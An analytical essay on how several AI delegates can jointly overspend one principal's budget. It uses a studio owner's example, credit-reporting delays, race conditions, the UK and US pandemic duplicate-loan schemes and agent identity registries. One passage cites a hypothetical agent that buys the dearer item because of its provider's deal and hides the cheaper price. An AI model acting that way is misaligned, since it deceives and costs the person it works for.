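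A seller paid at the time of sale needs to know whether the payment will clear. If the studio has $20,000 in the bank, its payment is just as likely to clear after it has passed the owner's $1,000 limit.

Sellers' terms and bank practice also tend to leave the loss with the customer. Thubron, in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, reports that the American retailer Target changed its terms in March 2026 so that purchases by an AI agent the customer has authorised count as "transactions authorized by you." Target's ordinary returns policy still applies. An identity-security executive quoted in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* says banks take a similar view. The article names American Express as the only card provider offering protection against incorrect AI purchases. Even that protection may not help the studio owner, because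 none of her delegates made an error.

A seller still carries some risk after being paid. Mastercard tells developers that chargeback rights, which let a cardholder dispute a payment and perhaps get it back, still apply to purchases by agents. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that customers may exploit this to reverse purchases they regret. Greenwood argues in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce* that the merchant may be responsible if a customer calls such a purchase fraudulent, but says there is no definitive ruling.

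This gives a paid merchant some reason to care about overspending, but often not enough to refuse the sale. Suppose a shop makes $40 on a sale that stands and loses $60 on one that the customer reverses. Selling is profitable on average unless the chance of a reversal is above 40 percent, because $40 ÷ ($40 + $60) = 0.4. If the goods cost the shop $360 and are never returned, the threshold falls to 10 percent. The threshold is much higher for a website selling advertising space that would otherwise stay empty, because a reversed sale costs it little. The principal's private limit matters to these sellers only as a clue that she might dispute the purchase.

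Payment companies can also refuse transactions, but for other reasons. In its discussion of standards for agents, Mastercard notes that rapid, repeated purchases can look like a fraud bot's and be declined. A fraud filter might therefore block five small purchases that the principal wanted but allow three large ones, made days apart, that take her over her limit.

**Deferred payment.** The printer that gives the studio 30 days to pay is lending it $450 for a month, so it has reason to check the studio's other debts. But it will compare them with what the studio can pay, not with what the owner planned to spend on a trade fair. If the studio can easily pay $1,540, the printer can see every commitment and still sensibly accept the order. The printer's interest matches the owner's only if the $1,000 she planned to spend is also about as much as she can afford. The hotel that takes payment on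 arrival risks an empty room instead, and can protect itself by asking for a deposit.

The advertising seller collects $190 a month and can stop showing the advertisements if the studio stops paying, so it risks little by signing. It may value the contract because it commits the studio to three months. A mobile carrier that hands over a financed phone on the first day has much more to lose, which is why the carriers described by Equifax have a problem so close to a lender's.

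### Could the law give merchants a reason?

Lawyers have long dealt with agents who exceed private instructions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that, under *ostensible authority*, a deal can bind a principal who never expressly authorized the agent to make it. The principal's words or conduct must have led the other party to believe that the agent had the authority, and the other party must have reasonably relied on that impression.

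The studio's merchants may not need the doctrine, because each delegate kept within the $600 cap that the owner had actually given it. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a human agent who is allowed to spend $100 on a delivery, spends $150, and may have to pay the extra $50 personally. If the studio owner had sent three people instead of three AI delegates, none of them would have exceeded their own cap, so there would be no overspending to recover from them. Riedl and Desai also caution that legal penalties discipline human agents but not software.

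The word "reasonably" could matter more if the owner told every delegate not to take her total above $1,000. A merchant that had seen this limit in a shared record would find it harder to claim that it reasonably relied on a delegate's authority to exceed the limit. The merchant would have a legal reason to refuse the sale, but also a reason to avoid looking at the record. Lawmakers could deal with that by requiring merchants to check, but this would slow ordinary sales.

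### Who else could stop the purchase

A bank will refuse a payment if the account is empty and has no overdraft. Kiplinger passes on the advice to give an AI agent a dedicated bank account with a limited balance. If the studio owner put $1,000 in one such account and connected all three delegates to it, the balance would cap their combined spending without any cooperation between vendors. The bank would not need to know about the trade fair or how much she had planned to spend.

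This works well when delegates pay as soon as they make a deal. But on the day of the studio's last deal, only the first $190 advertising payment had left the bank, so the dedicated account would not have prevented any of the three deals. After she paid the hotel, the account would hold $290, too little for the $450 printing bill. The bank would refuse that payment, and she would still owe the printer.

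Another possibility is to show the total to the delegates themselves, since they are supposed to act for her. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested something similar with a team of three AI agents that shared a limit of 20 commands. In five ordinary runs, the team issued between 57 and 72 commands. Showing the agents a live count reduced the median from 70 to 29, but four of five runs still exceeded 20. No run exceeded the limit when the software running the agents refused the twenty-first command.

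Fixed shares of 14 commands for one agent and 6 for another also kept all five runs within the limit. Those shares suited the task, but equal shares of the studio's $1,000 would have ruled out the hotel. Heng works at an AI company, and the tests covered one model on one task and counted commands rather than dollars. Still, a visible total clearly helped but wasn't enough, even though every agent was working for the same team, and software that the agents could not overrule had to refuse the excess commands.

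### When the principal misleads the counterparties

The studio owner is at risk from her own delegates, but delegates could also put counterparties at risk. Suppose a business owner tells ten delegates to apply to ten lenders for $10,000 each in the same minute. Each delegate can truthfully state that the business has no other loans. If all ten lenders approve and she accepts, she owes $100,000. This is loan stacking done by software, and a lender that saw the other nine applications would have good reason to stop.

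| | Delegates overcommit their principal | A principal uses delegates to mislead counterparties |
|---|---|---|
| Who intends the excess? | Nobody | The principal |
| Who bears the loss? | The principal, and unpaid sellers if she cannot pay | Lenders and sellers that gave credit, and the principal if she defaults |
| Who wants the record? | The principal | Lenders and sellers that give credit |
| Who can refuse? | Vendors, a bank when the money runs out, and merchants, though merchants often have no reason to | Each lender or seller, for its own protection |

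A credit bureau fits the case of the ten loans much better than it fits the studio's. The lenders want the record, can act on it, and lose money if they don't. They also have more reason to insist on knowing who the principal is than a shop that has already been paid does. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that someone who does not know a principal's identity cannot assess her assets or creditworthiness.

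Economists call it *common agency* when one agent serves several principals. A borrower with several lenders loosely resembles this, because each lender wants the same person to repay it. The studio has the reverse arrangement, with one principal and several agents. Lenders who cannot see one another's loans each have money to protect, but the studio's vendors and merchants may lose nothing when the total is too high, and the owner bears the loss.

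Both problems can occur together. Suppose the studio owner asks three delegates to arrange funding for a larger project, and each signs for a $10,000 loan. She wanted $10,000 in all and now owes $30,000. Nobody meant to deceive the lenders, but each lender decided without seeing the other two loans. A shared record might protect her, because a lender that saw the other loans could refuse. But it would refuse only if $30,000 looked like too much for the studio to repay. If the studio could afford it, all three lenders might still lend, leaving her with three times the debt she wanted.

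There seems to be no documented 2026 case of delegates from several vendors overcommitting their principal, or of a principal using delegates to stack loans. Heyneman's $30,000 fee involved one agent and one commitment. FICO's *Your Customer's AI Agents Are Coming* predicts that customers' agents will shop for loans and negotiate terms on their own, but this is a forecast from a company that sells software to banks. The absence of cases is weak evidence that the problems are rare, because a consultant told CBS News that shopping by autonomous agents "isn't mainstream yet," and a principal who overspent through several vendors might see only a set of correct receipts.

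### Would one vendor be enough?

The studio owner could avoid much of this by hiring all three delegates from one vendor. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations deploy their own. A single organisation can impose a rule on all its agents, but once others are involved it has to rely on shared agreements and on infrastructure it does not control.

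Using one vendor is not enough. The fifty purchasing agents in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation all belonged to the same organisation, and they overspent until a shared ledger could block purchases. The studio owner's vendor would need to set a limit on her total commitments and check it before each delegate commits her to anything. But she would have to persuade only one company to do this, and that company would not need to share her records with competitors.

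One vendor could also divide the money more sensibly than fixed caps do. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI system estimated how much each part of a project would benefit from more money, and an algorithm then divided the budget. This preserved more of the project's quality than having the AI system divide it directly, especially when money was tight. For the studio, a similar method might fund the $520 hotel and reduce the print order.

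But principals do not always choose how many vendors they have. Amazon and Walmart each offer a shopping assistant, and Amazon's can complete a purchase when a price falls to a level the customer sets. Someone who uses both has two vendors without having planned it, much as a BNPL shopper can end up with several lenders. A vendor's running total also misses anything the principal buys without its delegates. If the studio owner books the hotel herself by phone, her delegates could still spend the full $1,000.

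Relying on one vendor also makes its loyalty more important. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds an item at both $425 and $450 and buys the more expensive one because its provider has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn of the lower price. A principal with a second vendor could at least compare their offers. A vendor that earns commission on purchases would lose income each time it enforced her limit, although it might lose her as a customer if it failed to enforce it.

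A single vendor with a working ledger would probably be enough for a one-person studio with three errands, provided the owner trusted the vendor and told it about her own purchases. A large company would find it much harder to put every commitment through one vendor if its departments buy different AI tools and its employees still sign some contracts themselves.

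## The delay before a commitment becomes visible

A shared record shows a lender only the loans that have already been added to it. In the United States, a new loan can take a month or more to appear in a credit file, which gives a borrower plenty of time to borrow from another lender. AI delegates can act within seconds, so their shared record would have to be updated far faster. Even then, several delegates could check an up-to-date record at the same moment and each find room for one more purchase, though their combined purchases might exceed the limit.

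### Where the time goes

A new loan stays hidden until the lender's next reporting day, and then while the credit bureau processes the records. It stays hidden even longer from a later lender that relies on a report it bought days or weeks ago.

The wait for the reporting day is usually the longest. A lender that reports monthly takes a copy of its accounts, called an extract, and sends it to the bureau. Experian's *CCDS File Layout Specification v2.1*, which covers data that UK banks share about business customers, lets each bank take its extract "at a time to suit the member", provided the data are up to date. With monthly extracts, a loan can wait from one day to about a month, depending on when it was made. If a lender makes its loans evenly through the month, the average wait is about 15 days.

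Experian checks the quality of a British lender's monthly file and loads it into the database overnight, according to *Welcome to CAIS*, its guide for lenders that contribute records. If the checks find anomalies, Experian may have to contact the lender before loading the file, so one formatting mistake could delay thousands of correct records.

Suppose a lender extracts its loan data on the first of each month and sends it to the bureau five days later. A borrower signs for a loan on 2 March, just missing the March extract. The loan is included in the 1 April extract, reaches the bureau on 6 April and appears in the credit file on 7 April. Another lender buys the borrower's report on 6 April and approves a loan on 16 April without buying a new report, so it misses a debt that is 45 days old. That is within the 30 to 60 days that Experian gives for car loans.

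Hard inquiries appear much sooner because no lender has to send them in. The bureau adds the entry itself when it supplies the report, so other lenders may be able to see it the same day. The 30-day figure that one executive gave Reuters in 2016 fits new loans better than inquiries. But an inquiry appears only at the bureau the lender consulted, so a lender that buys its report from Equifax will not see an inquiry that TransUnion recorded an hour earlier.

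### How many commitments fit into the delay

A formula gives the maximum number of commitments a borrower can make before the first becomes visible. Let *L* be the total delay, including the age of the report, and let *a* be the time the borrower needs to complete each commitment. If the first commitment happens at time zero, the others follow at *a*, 2*a*, 3*a* and so on. Counting the first, ⌈*L*/*a*⌉ commitments happen before time *L*, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

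The number of providers, *N*, also sets a limit. Each lender can see its own loans, so assume it will make only one. If each commitment is worth *c*, then:

maximum exposure = *c* × min(*N*, ⌈*L*/*a*⌉)

If a loan takes 30 days to become visible, a borrower who takes out one $10,000 loan a day has time for 30 loans before the first one shows up. But if there are only five lenders and each lends once, the borrower can owe at most $50,000. The fifth loan comes 26 days before the first becomes visible.

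If delegates complete a purchase every 2 seconds and the record shows each purchase after 60 seconds, 30 commitments again fit into the delay, as long as there are enough providers. At $50 each, they total $1,500. A one-minute delay hides as many purchases by these delegates as a 30-day delay hides loans to someone who borrows once a day, because only the ratio of *L* to *a* matters.

The table shows how many commitments can go unnoticed with five providers.

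| Pace of commitments | 30-day delay | 12-day delay | 1-day delay | 1-minute delay | 2-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One a day | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One every 2 seconds | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Faster reporting does not prevent any commitments until the delay falls to (*N* − 1) × *a*. For someone who takes one loan a day, each from a different one of five lenders, that threshold is four days, so cutting the delay from 30 days to five would not prevent any of the loans. For the delegates, the threshold is 8 seconds.

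The formula gives a ceiling, since some providers will refuse and some deals will take longer. It also assumes that commitments are made one after another. When ten delegates apply to ten lenders in the same minute, *a* is close to zero and only the number of lenders limits the total. If a vendor allows several purchases up to a cap, *c* can stand for the cap. For the studio owner's three vendors, the total is then the $1,800 their caps allowed, provided the delay is long enough for all three to act.

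A principal who knows the delay can allow for it by stopping her delegates early. In the one-minute example, a delegate that checks the record may miss up to 29 recent purchases, worth $1,450. If her real limit is $5,000, she can tell the delegates to refuse any purchase that would take the visible total above $3,550, so the true total cannot pass $5,000. But when purchases come slowly and nothing is hidden, she may be unable to spend the last $1,450. The method suits many small purchases, but it would be useless to the studio owner, because two hidden deals of up to $600 each could exceed her whole $1,000 limit.

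### Faster reporting in India, and instalment loans

India has moved further towards frequent reporting than the United States or the UK. Its lenders already had to report at least once a fortnight. In 2025 the Reserve Bank of India replaced this with weekly files of changes, on the grounds that lenders increasingly rely on credit reports and need recent information (*RBI issues Amendment Directions to amend Credit Information Reporting Directions, 2025*, 2025). The directions for commercial banks (Reserve Bank of India, 2025) took effect on 1 July 2026.

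The legal site TaxGuru sets out the timetable for non-bank lenders, which started on the same day. They must report their accounts as of the 9th, 16th, 23rd and last day of each month. They have four days after each interim date to send the changes, and must send a full file by the 5th of the next month. A loan made on the 1st enters the data for the 9th and must reach the bureaus by the 13th, so the longest wait for a punctual lender is about 12 days, plus processing time.

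As the table shows, this change should help a good deal against someone who borrows every week, because they could take only two hidden loans instead of five. It does nothing against someone who borrows from five lenders in five days, or against a delegate that can apply to all five in one afternoon.

In the United States and the UK, the change for BNPL loans has been that some lenders now report them to credit bureaus. Affirm announced in 2025 that it would report all its instalment loans to Experian from April and to TransUnion from May. In the UK, Klarna has reported loans to the same two bureaus since June 2022. British rules due to take effect in July 2026 require BNPL lenders to check that customers can afford to repay, so those lenders have more reason to want one another's records. But a bureau that receives BNPL records can still leave them out of the reports that most lenders buy.

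Monthly reporting also works badly for these loans. Suppose the loan of 2 March in the earlier example was a four-part plan for a $142 purchase. By the time it appears in the credit file on 7 April, the shopper has made three of the four payments and owes about $35, so other lenders could not see the plan when the shopper owed the most. The shopper makes the last payment on 13 April, but the file still shows a debt until the next month's data arrive on 7 May. A five-year car loan has the same problem for only a small part of its term.

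### Why instant reporting is not enough

Suppose the studio owner's vendors share a record in which every commitment appears the instant a delegate makes it. At 10 o'clock all three delegates check the record, which shows that she has her full $1,000 left. The hotel costs $520, the printing $450 and the advertising $570, so each deal fits on its own. A few seconds later all three delegates sign, and the record immediately shows a total of $1,540.

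The record was always accurate and every delegate checked it, yet she overspent by the same amount as she did without it. The reporting delay was zero, but each delegate acted on information that was a few seconds old. In the formula, this gap between checking and committing is part of *L*, as is the age of a lender's credit report. If delegates take 10 seconds to complete a deal after checking, and one of them completes a deal every 2 seconds, five commitments can go through during that gap without appearing in the delegate's check.

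Programmers call this a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which of several processes acts first. Faster delegates would shorten the gap but not remove it. Delegates may also often act at the same time. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, a single price alert gave all fifty purchasing agents a reason to buy at once.

The solution is to check what is left and record the commitment in one step. The travel delegate asks the software to reserve $520 instead of asking how much is left. The software confirms that $520 is available and deducts it before handling any other request. The printing delegate then finds $480 left and reserves $450. The advertising delegate asks for $570, but only $30 is left, so it cannot sign and the total committed stays at $970.

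This works only if a delegate cannot commit its principal without a reservation. The delegate must also release the money if the deal falls through, or $520 will stay reserved for a hotel room that nobody booked. Reservations could expire automatically, but then a delegate that signed after the expiry would create a commitment that the record no longer included.

A reservation system keeps the total within the limit but doesn't choose the best purchases. If the advertising delegate had asked first, it would have taken $570 and left $430, too little for either the hotel or the printing. The studio owner would have had advertising for her place at a trade fair, but no hotel room and no printed material to hand out.

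A looser arrangement is for each delegate to record its intended purchase before checking the total. At least one of any two delegates will then see the other's entry, because each records its own before it looks. But if the studio's three delegates all record their plans and then all look, each sees a total of $1,540 and withdraws, and the owner gets nothing. They would need a rule for deciding which of them goes ahead. A hard inquiry is somewhat similar because it enters the credit file before the loan does, but it does not state an amount, and other lenders can ignore it. Some US states go further and require payday lenders to check a shared database before they lend.

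### The Bounce Back Loan Scheme

On 4 May 2020 the UK government launched the Bounce Back Loan Scheme, a very large lending programme whose shared check arrived after much of the money had gone out. The scheme offered each small business one loan of up to £50,000 or a quarter of annual turnover, whichever was less. Commercial lenders made the loans and the government guaranteed them in full. Lenders could not refuse anyone on credit or affordability grounds, and the government expected them to pay most applicants within 24 hours.

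The rule of one loan per business was an aggregate limit that was unusually easy to check, because a lender only needed to know whether the business had applied elsewhere. It did not have to add up debts or judge what the business could repay. Yet lenders assessed applications independently and at first could not detect an application to another lender, according to *Investigation into the Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2020) by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. The British Business Bank, the state-owned body that ran the scheme, had warned before the launch that there was no time to agree on a way to detect duplicate applications.

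Lenders approved 268,173 loans in the first week, or more than 38,000 a day, according to evidence from the banking trade body UK Finance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). By the end of May, they had approved about 699,000 loans worth £21.3 billion, roughly 45 percent of the £47 billion the scheme eventually lent.

The duplicate check started on 2 June. Cifas, a fraud prevention service that British lenders already used, created a database of applications from across the scheme. Lenders uploaded their applications, searched for others from the same business, and reviewed any matches under their usual fraud procedures. Because the database held applications as well as completed loans, a lender could in principle learn of a rival's loan before the money went out, which it could not have done from a monthly credit file.

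At first, joining the database was voluntary. BEIS's *Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2020), a briefing from the UK business department to ministers on 11 June, reported that every accredited lender had signed up but some were not yet using the system. Officials recommended making the system compulsory so that the database would stay complete as new lenders joined. The British Business Bank's *BBLS* (2020), an email to lenders on 25 June, announced that the government had agreed. By the time the check became mandatory on 26 June, lenders had made 61 percent of the scheme's loans by value, or £28.7 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2021).

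#### Uploading without checking

Even then, some of the largest banks were not checking all their applicants. In March 2022, members of Parliament asked five of them when they had started. The table gives their answers, from the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022).

| Bank | When it began checking for duplicates |
|---|---|
| NatWest | Within a couple of weeks of the system's release |
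| Santander | Early July 2020 |
| Barclays | Mid-July 2020 |
| Lloyds | First week of August 2020 |
| HSBC | End of June 2020 for new customers, 8 December 2020 for everyone |

HSBC had been uploading its applications since the end of May. Karl Reid, who ran its government lending, told the committee that other banks could therefore see them. He said the bank had received more than 30,000 applications a day at the peak and was under pressure to pay within 24 hours.

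His answer covers only half the problem. If a business with accounts at both banks borrowed from HSBC in August and applied to Barclays in September, Barclays could find the HSBC application and refuse. If the business applied to Barclays first, that application was recorded, but HSBC was not yet checking existing customers against the database. By the time HSBC checked everyone, lenders had made about 92 percent of the scheme's loans by value.

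#### How many businesses borrowed twice

The usual estimate is that up to 2.3 percent of the applications approved before the check went live were duplicates. That would be up to about 16,000 of the 699,000 loans approved by the end of May. The percentage came from the Cifas system, which compared the applications once lenders had uploaded them.

Later estimates are lower. Financial Reporter's *Bounce Back Loan fraud fears lower than previously anticipated* reports Equifax research that found 0.4 percent of companies in the scheme had loans from more than one provider, and 0.3 percent had borrowed more than £50,000 in total. In the 2022 hearing, Barclays put its duplicates with other lenders at about 1,500, while NatWest knew of about 100 among some 300,000 loans. These figures do not measure quite the same thing. The earlier 2.3 percent is an upper estimate based on early applications, and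 it may include matches that lenders later cleared. Equifax counted companies, which could leave out many sole traders.

The formula helps explain why the number was not higher. Seven lenders had joined by the launch, and for 29 days they could not see each other's loans, so in theory a business could have borrowed seven times, up to £350,000. But Santander and Lloyds lent only to existing customers, and two large lenders told the National Audit Office that new customers might wait four to 12 weeks for an account, which could use up the whole period without a check. For most businesses, then, *N* was the number of banks where they already had an account, often just one.

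Many more people submitted repeat applications to the same lender, which could catch them because it both held the record and ran the check. BEIS reported that up to 10 percent of the applications at some lenders were repeats, though some of those applicants may have just been impatient.

#### Could the check have come sooner?

The government said in its defence that building the check before the launch would have delayed the money. A survey of accountants in April 2020 suggested that a third of businesses would probably not find enough cash for more than two weeks of lockdown, so even a month's delay could have closed many of them. Once the check existed, lenders using it still aimed to pay most applicants within 24 hours, though in late June the British Business Bank gave them up to 48 hours for high-risk groups. The time needed to build the system therefore mattered much more than the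 time each check took.

Switzerland launched a similar scheme on 25 March, almost six weeks before the British one, and checked centrally for multiple applications. The National Audit Office does not say whether the Swiss check came before payment. If it did, checking before payment was possible even for a government in as much of a hurry as Britain's.

British lenders also had little financial reason to hurry. The British Business Bank's *Bounce Back Loan Scheme* (2026), a letter to UK Finance that the Covid-19 Inquiry later released, assured lenders that they would keep the government guarantee on duplicate loans made before the check went live. This was fair, since lenders could not have spotted those duplicates, but it left taxpayers with the loss.

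The one-loan rule hurt honest borrowers too. A few businesses typed the wrong figure on the form and received less than they needed. The British Business Bank refused to let them apply again, because exceptions would have made fraud easier and created more work for lenders. A business that had borrowed £5,000 by mistake was barred from a second loan, just like one that had borrowed £50,000. The government did not let borrowers top up their loans to the maximum until November 2020. A limit on the total owed would have avoided this, but lenders would have had to share the amounts and keep them up to date.

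Nobody seems to have measured how many duplicate loans the check prevented. The British Business Bank began formally testing it about 14 months after its introduction, when the scheme had already closed to new applicants. Some duplicate applications had continued, so the National Audit Office concluded that the check had not deterred people from trying. The check may still have prevented duplicate loans, because a lender could catch a second application and refuse it.

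## Recognising the same borrower or principal at different firms

Matching means recognising that records held by different firms concern the same borrower or principal. A missed match leaves one person's records in separate files, so their total looks too small, and even a system that checks and records each commitment in one step can still approve too much. A false match puts two people's records in one file, so a lender may refuse one of them because of the other's debts.

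A matching rule that reduces missed matches usually increases false matches, and vice versa. Suppose a lender treats two records as the same person only if the name, address and date of birth all agree. It will miss a borrower who moved house between loans. If it ignores the address, it will find her, but it may also merge the records of two women named Maria Garcia who were born on the same day.

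A limit on borrowing can fail even when it is enforced with an identity number, which seems to avoid this choice because no two people should share one. In 2020 the US government relied on such a number to enforce a limit of one loan per business, but still approved about 20,000 borrowers more than once.

### The Paycheck Protection Program

Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program in March 2020 to help small businesses keep paying their staff during the pandemic. About 5,460 private lenders made the loans, and the Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, guaranteed them in full. By the time the programme closed on 8 August, lenders had approved 5.2 million loans worth about $525 billion. Each borrower could have only one loan, and had to certify on the application form that it had not received another and would not receive one.

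Britain's Bounce Back Loan Scheme began without a shared check, but the American Paycheck Protection Program sent every loan through a central system, E-Tran. Lenders had to submit each application to the SBA and obtain a loan number. E-Tran was supposed to reject an application if it had already processed one with the same tax identification number. *Duplicate Loans Made Under the Paycheck Protection Program* (2021), a report by the SBA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, describes two large gaps that let duplicates through.

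One gap arose when a script for catching duplicates stopped working. Applications had piled up after the first $349 billion ran out, so the SBA let lenders with at least 5,000 applications submit them in bulk. It allowed this only once, for at least 724,224 loans. The script compared these applications with earlier ones and rejected duplicates, but it was down for 14 hours before the SBA noticed on 1 May. The agency repaired the script but never went back to check the applications from those 14 hours. It attributed 5,377 duplicate loan numbers to the failure.

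The other gap was in how E-Tran matched applications. A tax identification number can be a social security number, which identifies a person, or an employer identification number, which identifies a business. Some small businesses could use either. Suppose a self-employed plumber applies to one bank with her social security number and to another with her employer number. E-Tran searches for the employer number, finds no earlier use of it, and issues a second loan number. E-Tran also missed some duplicates where lenders had entered the same nine digits both times but labelled them as different types of number. The SBA attributed 34,832 of the 40,209 duplicate loan numbers it identified, or 87 percent, to this gap.

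Those 40,209 numbers belonged to about 20,000 borrowers, so only about half were surplus. The count apparently includes both numbers in each pair.

Few of these borrowers could have planned to exploit the gap between the two kinds of tax number, because only lenders could enter data in E-Tran, and the SBA knew of no one who had done so deliberately. Some duplicates came from lenders that sent the same application through several SBA platforms, or submitted an old application without checking that the borrower still wanted the loan. Not every duplicate was a clerical accident, though, since the SBA Office of Inspector General was also pursuing criminal cases over duplicate loans to the same business.

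### How many borrowers received the money twice

A loan number allowed a lender to pay out a loan but did not show that it had done so. The Inspector General's staff therefore searched the payment data up to 31 August 2020 for borrowers who had received more than one loan. They found 4,260 borrowers with 8,731 loans, worth about $692 million in total.

| How the auditors matched the loans | Borrowers | Loans | Amount paid |
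|---|---|---|---|
| Same tax identification number | 2,689 | 5,382 | About $329 million |
| Same business name and address | 1,571 | 3,349 | About $364 million |

The $692 million is more than the government stood to lose on these duplicates, because it includes each borrower's first loan. If every borrower was entitled to one loan, 4,471 of the 8,731 loans were surplus.

E-Tran was built to compare tax numbers, so it should have caught all 5,382 loans that shared a tax number with another loan. Only 2,225 of them were on the SBA's own list of duplicates. The tax number was a sound identifier, but E-Tran could not compare tax numbers while the script was down, and the SBA also blamed badly formatted data from lenders.

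The name-and-address search could find borrowers who had used two tax numbers, but it could also treat separate businesses as one borrower. Franchisees, who own individual outlets of a chain, sometimes use the same corporate name and address. One "borrower" received 17 payments totalling about $1.3 million, or roughly $76,000 each. That could be one business that applied 17 times, or 17 outlets that each took the one loan they were allowed. Multiple payments could have other innocent explanations, such as an increase in a partnership's loan to cover the partners' own pay.

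A rule that wrongly flagged just one loan in 5,000 would still flag about 1,000 of the programme's 5.2 million loans by mistake. For this reason the auditors called their cases "potential" duplicates, and they did not check loan files or interview borrowers. Their count could also be too low, because both searches would have missed a plumber who used two tax numbers and whose two banks wrote her address differently.

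The SBA added controls between May and August. It restricted which businesses could apply with a social security number, rejected tax numbers of the wrong type for the business, and flagged suspected duplicates for lenders to investigate. It estimated that these changes had prevented 685,529 duplicate loan numbers, but did not give the SBA Office of Inspector General enough evidence to confirm this. Of the 5,382 loans that shared a tax number, the SBA approved 1,184, or 22 percent, after it introduced the first of these controls.

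Some of the later duplicates were avoidable. From 23 to 30 June, the SBA switched off controls so that it could work with lenders on the duplicates it had already found. Lenders kept making loans during that time, including new duplicates. Recovering the money was also slow. By July, the SBA knew of at least 32 borrowers who had returned a second loan and at least 154 who had not.

### One studio owner, three identifiers

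The SBA at least had numbers that identified borrowers. A number that identifies only an AI delegate doesn't show whom the delegate works for. If the studio owner's travel delegate is agent 17 and her printing delegate is agent 52, nobody can tell from those numbers that the hotel booking and the printing order are both her commitments and should be added together.

Suppose her three vendors now share a record that reserves money before each deal and blocks any deal that would take her total over $1,000. She signed up with the travel vendor using her personal email address, with the printing vendor using her company's registration number, and with the advertising vendor using a payment card. Unless something links these identifiers, she will appear in the record as three customers, each with a $1,000 limit.

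| Identifiers that the record links | What happens | Total committed |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three deals pass | $1,540 |
| Email and company (hotel and printing) | These deals total $970 and pass, and so does the advertising | $1,540 |
| Email and card (hotel and advertising) | These deals would total $1,090, so the record refuses the advertising | $970 |
| Company and card (printing and advertising) | These deals would total $1,020, so the record refuses the advertising | $970 |
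| All three | The record refuses the advertising | $970 |

A partial match can therefore be as good as a complete one or useless, depending on which commitments it links. Matches can also break later. If she replaces her card or starts paying from a cryptocurrency wallet, she may get a new file with a fresh $1,000.

Looser matching could hurt her too. Suppose the record counts everyone at the same business address as one customer, and a photographer in the same building has already committed $600. The record would then block her $520 hotel booking, although she had spent nothing.

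Whether to link two parties sometimes depends on what the total is for. The studio owner and her company may be separate in law, and a lender to the company may have no claim on her personal debts. But her budget for the trade fair should include both the printing the company ordered and the hotel she booked herself.

She has an advantage over the SBA because she wants the vendors to recognise her. She could make up a long random code for the trade fair and give it to all three. The record could then add up her commitments without including her name. This would not work against the business owner who sends ten delegates to ten lenders, who would give each lender a different code. Protecting lenders requires an identifier that a borrower cannot easily get several of.

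### What agent registries identify

Many agents already have public identifiers through ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on blockchains, which are ledgers kept jointly by many computers. The standard went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent without needing approval. They receive a digital token that represents the agent's identity, and they can transfer this token to someone else. They can also attach a file describing what the agent does. A companion registry collects ratings of the agents.

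*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 173,473 agent registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and listed at least one service. Most of the rest were placeholders. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Anyone who treated that account as the principal behind the agents could have counted thousands of unrelated people as one.

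*Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the total had reached 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 blockchains by 1 September. On BNB Chain, 264,877 addresses had registered an average of 1.2 agents each, which is consistent with people creating many addresses to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 each. A limit on each address would restrain the heavy users on Avalanche but not somebody on BNB Chain who used a new address every time. The number of people behind the 321,100 addresses is unknown and could be far smaller.

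The ratings show that a rule that applies to addresses is easy to evade. The registry stops an agent's owner from rating the agent, but the owner can put a little money in a new wallet and post the rating from there. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median cost of posting a rating was between $0.0027 and $0.055, depending on the blockchain. The plumber in the loan programme could get past E-Tran because she had two numbers, and an agent's owner can have as many wallets as they like.

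The researchers looked for wallets that might belong together by tracing who first put money into each reviewer's wallet and grouping those with a common source. This flagged 59 to 91 percent of reviewers as probably coordinated. This matching rule can also make both errors. It could join strangers whose first funds came from the same company, and miss a person who funds each wallet from a different source. The researchers recommend limiting the influence of each principal rather than each address, but someone must then establish who each principal is.

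*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) calls it an open problem to stop one operator from appearing as many independent agents. People can prove they are unique with fingerprints, eye scans or social connections, but an agent has no body and costs almost nothing to copy. However, an aggregate limit doesn't require unique agents. The studio owner could use a hundred copies of the same delegate if they all drew on one $1,000 limit. She must not be able to appear as two people herself, and a check that she is one particular human could help with that. It would not help with companies, since one person can own several.

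A more detailed description of an agent may still not identify the studio owner it acts for. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should go beyond a name or wallet address to include its operator, software version, permitted tasks and authority over a wallet. But "operator" could mean the vendor that runs the agent. A record that grouped agents by vendor would link the studio owner to all of the travel vendor's other customers and fail to link her own three delegates to one another.

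A system can sometimes cap a total without matching identities. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) does this for agents that pay unknown service providers, some of which may be fakes run by one fraudster. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and a payment must travel along a chain of these trust links, using up some of each link's capacity. Suppose honest agents have only two links to the fraudster, each worth $10. Whether the fraudster invents four providers or 10,000, honest agents can have no more than $20 at risk with all of them together, because every payment has to cross one of the two links.

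The system limits how much payers can lose to dishonest sellers, but not how much one principal has committed through several delegates. The same idea would protect the studio owner only if all her commitments had to pass through one point. Her payments pass through her bank account, but her delegates can sign contracts without using it.

### A legal entity for each principal's agents

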